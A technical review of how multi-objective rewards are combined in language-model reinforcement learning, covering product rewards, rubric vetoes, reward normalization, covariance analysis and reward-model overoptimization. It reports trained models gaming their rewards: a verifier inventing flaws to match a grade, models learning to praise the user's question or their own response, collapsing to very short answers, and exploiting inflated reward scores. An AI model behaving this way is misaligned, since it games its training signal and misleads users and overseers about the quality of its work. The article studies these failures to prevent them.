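*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a product of rewards to train a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a mathematical proof and grades the proof as 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier's reward was a format check multiplied by a score reward, which was 1 minus the distance between its grade and an expert's. The verifier could therefore get the full reward for correctly giving a flawed proof a low grade, even if it invented the problems it listed.

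They closed the loophole with a third factor:

> verifier reward = format · score · meta-verification.

A second model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the grade. If the grade is right but the meta-verifier gives the analysis a zero, the total reward is zero, whereas an equally weighted average of the score and meta-verification rewards would be 0.5. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier produced both these quality scores and the training reward, so part of the gain could reflect its mistakes.

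For the model that writes the proofs, Shao and colleagues combine a product with a sum. The model writes a proof and then grades it, and its reward is

> format · (0.76 · proof score + 0.24 · self-assessment).

The self-assessment term is the product of the accuracy of the model's grade and the meta-verification score. A model whose proof scores zero still gets 0.24 if it correctly identifies the flaws, but gets zero if it grades the proof as perfect. Multiplying the proof score by the self-assessment term would give zero in both cases, so the reward would not encourage the model to report a failed proof. Letting self-assessment compensate for a failed proof is useful here because an accurate assessment is valuable even when the proof is wrong. The experiments don't compare these rules with alternatives, so the paper's competition results aren't evidence for the product itself.

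### Vetoes and saturation in rubrics

Rubrics raise the same problem with many more criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard reward as a weighted share of the criteria that a response satisfies. A response that misses a critical criterion then loses only that criterion's weight. With ten equally weighted criteria, a medical answer could recommend a dangerous dose and still score 0.9 by satisfying the other nine.

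A veto prevents this. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric score by yes-or-no checks, each worth 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure reduces the reward to zero.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used a veto against tricks that their model had learned. They found recurring patterns in responses with unusually high rewards from early training runs, then wrote a rubric that detects two of them: praise for the user's question and praise for the response itself. Any response with either pattern gets zero, whatever its other merits. They say this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no figures for these improvements.

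They also use saturation, which reduces the extra credit for excelling on one criterion beyond a threshold. This has the same aim as the flat part of the log-sigmoid transform, although they give no formula. Their framework also includes functions that enlarge the differences between high-scoring responses, to make them easier to tell apart. They don't explain how to choose between the two, and they report results only for the system as a whole.

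A veto and a correctness gate both multiply a reward by a factor that can be zero, but they differ in how often that happens. Most responses may pass a check for flattery from the start, which leaves plenty of non-zero rewards to learn from, whereas a model may fail a hard mathematics problem every time. But a veto against praise has the same cold-start problem if nearly every response opens with praise. A single false alarm from a veto also removes all the credit for an otherwise good response.

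## Comparisons of aggregation rules on the same models

Most experiments so far compare one new rule with a weighted sum, and they use different models and data, so their results can't be used to rank the new rules. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang train the same language models with nine methods for combining objectives. All nine choose weights for the objectives and add up the weighted rewards or training updates. The study therefore doesn't test the log-sigmoid sum or a product of the scores for each response, but it shows how much a developer can gain by choosing better weights.

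### Nine ways to set the weights

Five of the methods combine rewards, and the other four combine gradients. An objective's gradient is the direction of parameter change that increases it fastest.

| Method | Combines | How it sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Rewards | Fixed and equal |
| Lagrangian | Rewards | Raises a criterion's weight while its average is below a target |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | Rewards | Raises the weight of criteria far below their best score |
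| PAMA | Rewards | Solves a minimum-length problem on the rewards |
| Dynamic weighting | Rewards | Adjusts the weights as training proceeds |
| MGDA | Gradients | Finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients |
| GradNorm | Gradients | Balances the lengths of the gradients |
| Nash-MTL | Gradients | Bargains over each update |
| FAMO | Gradients | Favours objectives that are improving slowly |

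Tchebycheff scalarization aims to improve the worst-performing criterion by minimizing the largest weighted shortfall. The shortfall on criterion i is zᵢ − Rᵢ, where zᵢ is the best score any response has reached and Rᵢ is the current average. The smooth version replaces the largest shortfall with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which makes it a soft minimum of the averages measured from their best scores. In Lu and Jiang's implementation, each step adds a tenth of a criterion's shortfall to the logarithm of its weight. If accuracy stays 0.5 below its best score and brevity stays 0.1 below, the ratio of accuracy's weight to brevity's grows by a factor of 7.4 over 50 steps.

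These shortfalls come from averages over a batch of responses. Each response's reward is still a weighted sum, so a wrong answer can make up for lost reward by being brief. C-MORAL instead applies its soft minimum to each molecule's own scores.

Nash-MTL applies Nash's bargaining solution to the update itself. The parties are the objectives, they bargain over the direction d in which to change the model's parameters, and no agreement means no change. If gᵢ is the gradient of objective i, a small step along d raises that objective in proportion to gᵢ · d. Maximizing the product of these gains is the same as maximizing

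> log(g₁ · d) + … + log(gₙ · d)

over steps of limited length. At the best step, d points in the same direction as the derivative of this sum, which is g₁/(g₁ · d) + … + gₙ/(gₙ · d). The update is therefore a weighted sum of gradients, and an objective that gains little from the joint step gets a large weight. If two gradients are at right angles and one is ten times as long, the longer one gets a tenth of the weight and both contribute equally.

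Nash-MTL combines gradients that each average over many responses, and it never multiplies the scores of a single response. It therefore cannot favor one response that meets two criteria over two responses that each meet one.

### The model mattered more than the method

The main comparison used MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, with three rewards that are each 0 or 1. A response gets the accuracy reward for the right answer, the clarity reward for a boxed answer and visible steps, and the conciseness reward for being shorter than the average response so far in training. Lu and Jiang trained the models with a form of REINFORCE and measured how far accuracy fell from its peak.

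On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine methods improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy. PAMA failed to learn the task. Under the linear sum, accuracy rose from 2% to about 50%, then fell to about 36% as responses shrank from 989 tokens to 113. MGDA's accuracy fell the most, dropping 42 percentage points from its peak. The Lagrangian method and smooth Tchebycheff ended with the highest accuracy, about 44%, but their responses were much longer.

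The same procedure gave very different results on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Only the linear sum traded away accuracy, which fell 20 points from its peak. PAMA failed again, and the other seven methods improved all three criteria. When Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO, the trade-off again appeared almost entirely on the Qwen2.5 models.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base was trained on accuracy alone, with three random seeds, to check that the extra objectives caused the decline. It ended at 54% accuracy, 6 points below its peak, while the linear sum lost 14 points. It also reached 89% on clarity without being rewarded for it, so the conciseness reward is more likely than the clarity reward to be responsible.

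The nine-way comparison doesn't extend to 7 and 8 billion parameters, where only the linear sum, dynamic weighting and the paper's own method, COVER, were tested. Accuracy fell from an early peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. It ended below its starting value on Llama 3.1 8B (0.50 to 0.38) and Ministral 8B (0.74 to 0.51), and fell slightly on DeepSeek 7B Chat (0.23 to 0.19). Qwen3-8B-Base again improved on every measure, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.31 to 0.80. Its responses also got shorter, but at about 650 tokens they left more room for working than the other four models' responses, which fell to about 100.

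The MATH-500 comparison of all nine methods used single runs and a test set of 100 problems. With that few problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone, which is too large to rank methods with similar scores. The study's results on IFEval, a test of following instructions, are more reliable because they average three seeds. The rewards on IFEval were the share of instructions followed, helpfulness (in practice, word count capped at 150 words) and conciseness.

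| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic weighting | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Lagrangian | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| PAMA | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| FAMO | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Ranked by the lowest of their three averages, dynamic weighting comes first and the plain linear sum second, but the gap between them is smaller than the variation between seeds. The soft minimum comes last, even though it is meant to protect the weakest criterion, because its model collapsed into one-token responses during training.

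The gradient methods, MGDA and Nash-MTL, may have had few conflicts to resolve. On three models that Lu and Jiang examined, the gradients of different objectives mostly pointed in neutral or slightly similar directions.

### When does a criterion improve?

Lu and Jiang derive a condition for a criterion to improve in a single small step. Take the exponential solution for ideal training and put the current model p in place of the starting model. With combined score s, the new probability of response y is p(y) · exp(s(y)/λ)/Z. For a small step, λ is large, so exp(s/λ) is close to 1 + s/λ and Z is close to 1 + s̄/λ, where s̄ is the current average of s. Dividing gives

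> new probability ≈ p(y) · (1 + (s(y) − s̄)/λ).

Multiplying by the score r on one criterion and summing over responses gives the change in that criterion's average:

> change in average r ≈ Cov(r, s)/λ.

Under the covariance law, a criterion improves on a prompt, to first order, only if the model's current responses with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on that criterion. The overall change is the average over prompts.

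The derivation works for any combined score, including the non-linear rules that the experiments left out. Suppose a model produces three responses equally often, with scores of (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.5), and the first criterion is lagging.

| Rule | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.5) | Covariance with the lagging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.007 |
| Sum of logs | −2.41 | −1.97 | −1.90 | +0.017 |
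| Product | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 | +0.002 |

The sum makes the lagging criterion worse, while the sum of logs and the product both improve it. Between the first response and the last, the lagging score triples and the other falls by 44%, and curved rules respond to such proportional changes. The product's values are close together, so its covariance is smaller and it would need a smaller λ to have the same effect.

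Curvature doesn't help the lagging criterion when its score rises by a smaller proportion than the other score falls. If the lagging scores were 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, with the other scores unchanged, the products would be 0.090, 0.077 and 0.060, and the lagging criterion would get worse under all three rules. No rule can help if every response has the same score on the lagging criterion.

Curved rules also give more weight to gains in the lower score, which may not be for the criterion that training is neglecting. For example, a response scoring 0.8 on accuracy and 0.3 on brevity has the same sum as one scoring 0.9 and 0.2, but its product is higher (0.24 versus 0.18), so the product rule ranks the less accurate response first.

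Curvature has no effect on additive rules when the scores are yes-or-no. A function of a 0/1 score takes only two values, so the sum of any functions of such scores is a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. For example, with a floor of 0.01, the sum of logs increases by 4.6 for each criterion that a response meets. On MATH-500, the log-sigmoid sum would therefore have amounted to another choice of weights.

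A product of 0/1 scores behaves differently because it equals 1 only when a response meets every criterion. Its covariance with each criterion is (average product) · (1 − average score on that criterion), which is never negative. But the covariance is zero if no response meets all the criteria. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base started with 2% accuracy and 3% clarity, so it would have had very little to learn from early in training.

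#### How well the law predicts

The experiments only partly support the law. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of training prompts, far more than any other criterion, and ended slightly below its starting value. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell by 14 points from its peak even though it had almost no negative covariances. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the share of programs passing their tests declined from the start of training despite a positive average covariance.

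Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatches to the law covering only one step. That can't be the whole explanation, because a series of small steps with positive covariance should keep raising accuracy. The law also assumes that training can adjust each prompt's responses separately, whereas a real update changes parameters that all prompts share.

Memorization could also explain the decline in accuracy. The MATH-500 split leaves about 300 training problems, and at 32 per step the model has trained on each one more than 30 times by step 315. It could have learned to give many of those answers briefly without working them out. Short correct answers would then keep the covariance positive in training while accuracy fell on new problems. In that case, even a product, which guarantees a non-negative covariance, might not have prevented the decline.

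A further theorem in the study offers an explanation for why models differ. It links the problem to how much probability a model already gives the best response and how well its internal gradients align. The explanation remains untested because calculating the necessary quantities takes too much computation for modern language models.

### Raising weights in response to covariance

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, starts with equal weights. It tracks a moving average of the covariance between each criterion's reward and how strongly the update reinforces each response. When a criterion's average falls below a target, COVER raises that criterion's weight. It never lowers a weight, although a criterion's share of the total falls when the other weights rise.

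The table gives three-seed averages on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, for different accuracy targets.

| Accuracy target | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear sum) | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 (default) | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The main improvement, from 0.358 to 0.435, requires a target of 0.40 and reduces conciseness. At the default target, COVER did no better than the linear sum, although it had lost only 4 points from its peak in a single run in the nine-method comparison.

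The covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached targets of 0.20 or above, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. With a target of 0.40, that weight grew to 74% of the total. At this setting, COVER steadily shifted weight towards accuracy, which a developer could schedule in advance without measuring covariance. A fairer baseline would be a linear sum that favours accuracy from the start. Lu and Jiang did test fixed weights on IFEval, setting them to COVER's average weights. COVER scored higher on following instructions (0.71 against 0.68), but the fixed weights scored higher on helpfulness (0.76 against 0.73).

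On MBPP, the pass rate fell by 0.090 with COVER, from 0.565 in the untrained model to 0.475, instead of by 0.141, but conciseness was again lower (0.720 against 0.864). These results come from single runs. COVER did not prevent a collapse on XSum, a summarization dataset, where summaries shrank to about four tokens and covered almost none of the reference.

### Normalizing each reward before adding

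A simpler change keeps the sum but puts the rewards on the same scale first. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, apply GRPO's standardization to each reward separately before adding:

> advantage = (r₁ − mean₁)/sd₁ + … + (rₙ − meanₙ)/sdₙ.

Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, so the reward that varies most has the most influence on the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the GRPO advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO normalizes each reward before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

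The covariance law quantifies the benefit of normalization. If two rewards have correlation ρ, the covariance of the first with their raw sum is sd₁ · (sd₁ + ρ · sd₂). With standard deviations of 1 and 5 and ρ = −0.5, this is −1.5, so the first criterion gets worse. After normalization, the covariance is sd₁ · (1 + ρ), or +0.5. It cannot be negative with two normalized criteria, but it can with three, for example if the first has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the others.

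Normalization does not help with the three responses in the earlier table, though, because their scores are perfectly opposed. The normalized scores cancel and every advantage is zero, whereas the sum of logs would still improve the lagging criterion.

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, partly because the model wrote in English, and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. Training with MO-GRPO slightly raised both scores. GPT-4o-mini rated the GRPO model's translations better than the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the MO-GRPO model's.

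In a similar experiment on Chinese, adding a penalty for text in the wrong language closed most of the gap between GRPO and MO-GRPO. GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. MO-GRPO's normalization had helped mostly by limiting the effect of a badly specified readability score.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested MO-GRPO on general instructions, using two opposed rewards: one for matching a reference length, and one from a reward model that gives longer responses higher scores. Training barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for opposed rewards, but it also means that training achieved very little.

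*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same normalized sum and then rescales the result across the whole batch. It addresses a different problem, which is that GRPO can give the same advantages to groups with different rewards. Suppose a group has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second response earns both rewards. GDPO doubles the advantages in that case, to −1.41 and 1.41, before the batch rescaling.

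On tool calling, averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its responses correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since adopted GDPO for a search agent, and *APE* (2026) has adopted it for rewriting image prompts.

GDPO still allows compensation, however. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained reasoning models to be correct and to stay under 4,000 tokens, both GRPO and GDPO maximized the easier length reward within about 100 steps, and accuracy dropped at first. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. A gate that gives the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The table shows the gate's effect on DeepSeek-R1-7B, tested on problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

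| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Among the trained models, only the one trained using GDPO with the gate was more accurate than the original. The gate weakened the length limit, so part of the gain may come from longer responses. Still, the experiment directly compares a plain sum with a partly multiplicative reward on one model, and normalization and the gate each helped when the other was in use. The results also fit C-MORAL's finding that GDPO with an arithmetic mean did worse than no training, and GEOMA's claim to improve on GDPO by decorrelating the rewards first.

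### Seven rules with AI feedback

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) compares a product with a sum. Its method, MORLAIF, splits human preferences into 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged pairs of responses on each principle, and Williams trained a separate preference model on each set of judgements. Williams then used PPO to train the language model on a combination of these models' scores.

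The seven rules were a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum, the median, a low quantile, the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores, and the geometric mean. All seven produced models that clearly beat one trained with a single preference model, and the differences between the rules were "indistinguishable from noise". Williams tested rules for predicting which of two responses people had preferred, and those also did about equally well.

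This is evidence that splitting up the preferences mattered more than how Williams recombined them. It is much weaker evidence that the aggregation rule never matters, because the comparison of trained models covered only GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, and used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge also picked the better response overall, so a response could win while failing one of the principles. Wang and colleagues, who did find an advantage for the log-sigmoid sum, counted a win only when a response passed a threshold on both criteria.

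Some of the 12 principles were fairly strongly correlated, which could also hide differences between the aggregation rules. When one response scores higher than another on nearly every principle, a sum, a minimum and a geometric mean all rank it higher. The rankings differ only when a response scores well on some principles and badly on others, and ordinary conversations may produce too few such responses for an average win rate to show the difference.

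## What happens when the reward scores are wrong

Most of the examples so far assume the component scores are correct. But reward models make mistakes, and training pushes the language model toward responses whose scores are mistakenly high. How much an aggregation rule helps depends on the kind of mistake.

### Three responses with correct scores

The table compares three responses to one prompt. The first score is the chance that a judge would prefer the response to the reference on harmlessness, and the second is the same chance for helpfulness. Response A scores (0.8, 0.8), B scores (0.3, 0.99) and C scores (0.6, 0.6).

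| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-odds | 2.77 | 3.75 | 0.81 | B, A, C |
| Mean probability | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | A, B, C |
| Product | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.36 | A, C, B |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.45 | −1.21 | −1.02 | A, C, B |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | A, C, B |
| Inada rule, both scores | 1.74 | 0.03 | 0.68 | A, C, B |

The last row applies the Inada rule, which doubles the penalty below the threshold and takes the logarithm above it, to the log-odds on both criteria. Transforming only harmlessness, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues did in their main experiment, would still put B first, by 2.90 to 2.26.

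Bounding the scores is enough to move A ahead of B. B's lead in helpfulness is 3.2 points on the log-odds scale but only 0.19 on the probability scale. The stricter rules also put the mediocre C ahead of the lopsided B. A developer who only wants to stop one extreme score from deciding the outcome may therefore not need to multiply the scores.

Every score here is correct, so if A really is the best response, B's win is an error caused by summing the raw scores. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) covers this case by defining a combined reward as hackable if, for every policy that maximizes it, some other policy has a lower combined reward but a higher true reward. The definition applies to the combined reward rather than to any single score, so hacking can occur even when each reward model is accurate.

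The paper's analysis treats true quality as an unknown function of the component scores. That works only if two responses with the same scores are always equally good, which isn't true when a reward model scores a response incorrectly.

### Two errors

Suppose the helpfulness model scores A at 0.999 instead of the correct 0.8. Suppose also that a fourth response, D, is dangerous but sounds responsible. Its correct scores are (0.05, 0.95), which would put it last under all six rules, but the harmlessness model scores it at 0.90 instead of 0.05. The table shows how much each error multiplies the response's weight (its probability before rescaling) under ideal training at λ = 1.

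| Rule | A's helpfulness: 0.8 read as 0.999 | D's harmlessness: 0.05 read as 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-odds | 250 | 171 |
| Inada rule, both scores | 3.3 | 1,150 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | 1.25 | 18 |
| Product | 1.17 | 2.2 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2.3 |

The first error does little harm under the concave rules. A was already good on helpfulness, so overstating its helpfulness raises its combined score only slightly. The minimum does not rise at all, because harmlessness is now A's lowest score.

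None of the rules handles the second error. D appears to score (0.90, 0.95), higher than A on both criteria, so every rule in the first table ranks it above A. No other formula that uses only these two scores could distinguish D from a response that truly deserves them. The developer would need more information, such as a second harmlessness model.

The Inada rule increases D's weight even more than the raw sum does. It doubles the penalty on bad scores, so a response also gains twice as much by appearing to avoid them. The factors for the product and the minimum are small partly because these utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a developer would normally pair them with a smaller λ.

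### How much one inflated score can gain

The log-sigmoid transform puts a firm limit on errors of the first kind. Ideal training multiplies a response's starting probability by P^(1/λ) for each criterion, where P is its estimated chance of being good. A response at the reference has P = 1/2, and P can never exceed 1. Above the reference, raising one component score can therefore multiply the response's weight by at most

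> (1 / (1/2))^(1/λ) = 2^(1/λ).

The limit is 2 at λ = 1 and 1,024 at λ = 0.1. It is lower for a response that starts above the reference. A starts at P = 0.8, so at λ = 0.1 its weight can grow by a factor of at most 1.25¹⁰, or about 9. Under the raw sum at the same λ, the error in A's score would multiply its weight by about 10²⁴, and a larger error would multiply it by more.

This limit is less reassuring at the settings Wang and colleagues used. Their combined reward used values of λ from about 0.11 down to 0.014, which give limits from several hundred to more than 10²¹. Such large limits are consistent with their finding that the transform reduced the use of shortcuts but did not eliminate it.

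The limit also doesn't apply to errors that raise a score from below the reference. At λ = 0.1, misreading D would multiply its weight by 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion. The centred sigmoid, which is bounded on both sides, would multiply it by about 4,900, and no error in one score could multiply a weight by more than exp(1/λ), or about 22,000. But the same bound limits how strongly training can discourage a response that the reward model correctly identifies as harmful.

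### How quality rises and then falls

The basic experiments on overoptimization date from 2022 to 2024 and used models much weaker than current ones, but researchers still use their design. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimized a language model against a proxy, and scored the result with the gold model.

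The gold score first rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

> R(d) = d · (α − β · log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. The slope is α − β − β · log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain disappears when log d = α/β, which is at 2.7 times the d of the peak, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. Past that point, the model is worse than it was before training, even if the proxy score is still rising.

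Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization. At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It fitted the same curve to these methods, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score, and the curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

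Aouad and colleagues recently updated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula relates performance to the KL divergence and the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. It explains 97% to 99% of the variation and holds for best-of-k and for policies built with the exponential solution.

A gold model can't reveal every error. Gao and colleagues point out that the design leaves out the difference between the labels and what people want, such as when an annotator picks an answer that only appears to meet their needs. D's misreading could come from this kind of error. If annotators had found similar answers harmless, a gold model trained on their judgements would probably make the same mistake.

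### Composite rewards and stopping points

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is a study of rewards that combine several components. Each component has a point beyond which a higher score goes with lower quality, and they found that the correlation between components significantly affects where these points are.

Suppose two scores are normally distributed in the starting model, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have correlation ρ. Ideal training on their sum raises both averages by (1 + ρ)/λ and moves the model a KL divergence of (1 + ρ)/λ² from the starting model. Raising each average by 3 therefore requires a KL divergence of 9/(1 + ρ).

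| Training reward | KL divergence needed to raise the first score by 3 |
|---|---|
| First score alone | 4.5 |
| Sum, correlation 0.5 | 6 |
| Sum, no correlation | 9 |
| Sum, correlation −0.5 | 18 |

For the same gain in score, the model changes four times as much in the last row as in the first. If a reward model becomes less reliable as responses move away from its training data, the same score may be trustworthy in the first case but not in the last. A developer who finds a safe stopping point for each component separately may therefore choose the wrong stopping point for the combination.

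Moskovitz and colleagues addressed this with constrained reinforcement learning, which tries to bring each component to its stopping point and hold it there. One way to write such an objective is to maximize

> −KL + μ₁ · (average r₁ − θ₁) + … + μₙ · (average rₙ − θₙ),

where θᵢ is the stopping point for component i. The weight μᵢ rises while the average score is below θᵢ and falls once the average is above it. The developer no longer has to choose the weights but does have to find the stopping points, which requires some measure of true quality.

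*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used this method with one learned reward model, training several models without a KL penalty, plotting their evaluation scores and choosing the most cautious stopping point. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the points during a single training run.

A stopping point serves a similar purpose to a reference reward, but it applies to the average score over many responses. So it doesn't enforce a logical AND on each response or keep individual scores within the range where the reward model is reliable.

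### Several reward models for one criterion

When a reward model misjudges a response, the natural remedy is to have other reward models score it too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. It compared combining their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

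This minimum protects against a single model overrating a response. If five harmlessness models make independent errors and each has a 10% chance of overrating a certain harmful response, the chance that all five do so is 0.001%. A minimum over different criteria, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, doesn't give this protection, because the helpfulness model doesn't measure harmlessness and can correctly give a harmful response a high score, as it does with D's 0.95.

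Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a language model with 1.4 billion and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-k sampling up to k = 12,500, the minimum and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

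Overoptimization was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Combining either rule with a small KL penalty therefore worked better than using a large KL penalty alone.

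The gold model in this experiment both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any bias in its scores counted as correct. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data instead and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more on the unusual responses produced by training or best-of-k sampling. Two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs performed better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarization task with the largest proxy models, the best-of-k win rate was 90% for the first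 kind of ensemble, 87.3% for the second, and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The choice of rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall, though it slightly beat the mean with smaller models on summarization. A minimum is meaningful only if each reward model's arbitrary zero point is fixed, so they added a penalty during training that pushed the two scores in each comparison to sum to roughly zero.

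No ensemble prevented errors that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model for helpfulness, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the source. Because a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors, models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

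They attribute these failures to unusual responses on which every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. Because the models agree, a penalty for disagreement has no effect, and even the lowest of their scores is too high.

Eisenstein and colleagues used much the same two evaluators as Wang and colleagues, and found more overoptimization with the prompted PaLM 2 model than with T5-XXL. Wang and colleagues' two-criterion win rates came from T5-XXL alone, so they may overstate how well the log-sigmoid sum held up at high KL divergences.

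*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses the difference between proxy and true rewards and uses it to explain why ensembles help. Basic statistics also supports using ensembles, since averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, though it leaves a shared error unchanged.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

A KL penalty can fail completely if some errors are large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, a distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance is 1/t², but not if it is exp(−t).

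Suppose a policy produces responses with a reward above t with probability a = 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the starting model. These responses contribute at least 10 to the average reward. If the starting model produces them with probability q, the KL divergence is roughly a · log(a/q). The table gives the exact values for the two tails.

| Extreme reward t | Share of responses | KL, tail of 1/t² | KL, tail of exp(−t) |
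|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when reward scores have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average measured reward with as little KL divergence as one likes. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality stays about where it started, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided true quality has no upper limit.

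An upper bound on each response's utility prevents a policy from gaining much by exploiting errors in a small share of responses. If no response can gain more than b over a typical one, exploiting errors in a share a of responses raises average utility by at most a · b, which approaches zero as a does. With the log-sigmoid transform, a response that scores at the reference can gain at most 0.69. Making 1% of such responses look perfect would therefore raise average utility by less than 0.007, however large their raw scores were.

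The other rules differ in how well they block it. The mean, product and minimum of probabilities all have an upper bound. The Inada rule has no upper bound, but its logarithm turns a 1/t² tail into an exponential one, which is light. The main Inada experiment leaves helpfulness untransformed, so the logarithm doesn't protect that score.

Multiplying unbounded scores can create a heavy tail. Suppose two independent gains each exceed t with probability exp(−t), so neither is heavy-tailed. Their product exceeds x whenever both gains exceed √x, which happens with probability exp(−2√x). This probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so the product is heavy-tailed. A Nash product of unbounded gains is therefore riskier as a reward than their sum. Taking the product's logarithm or bounding the gains first avoids the heavy tail.

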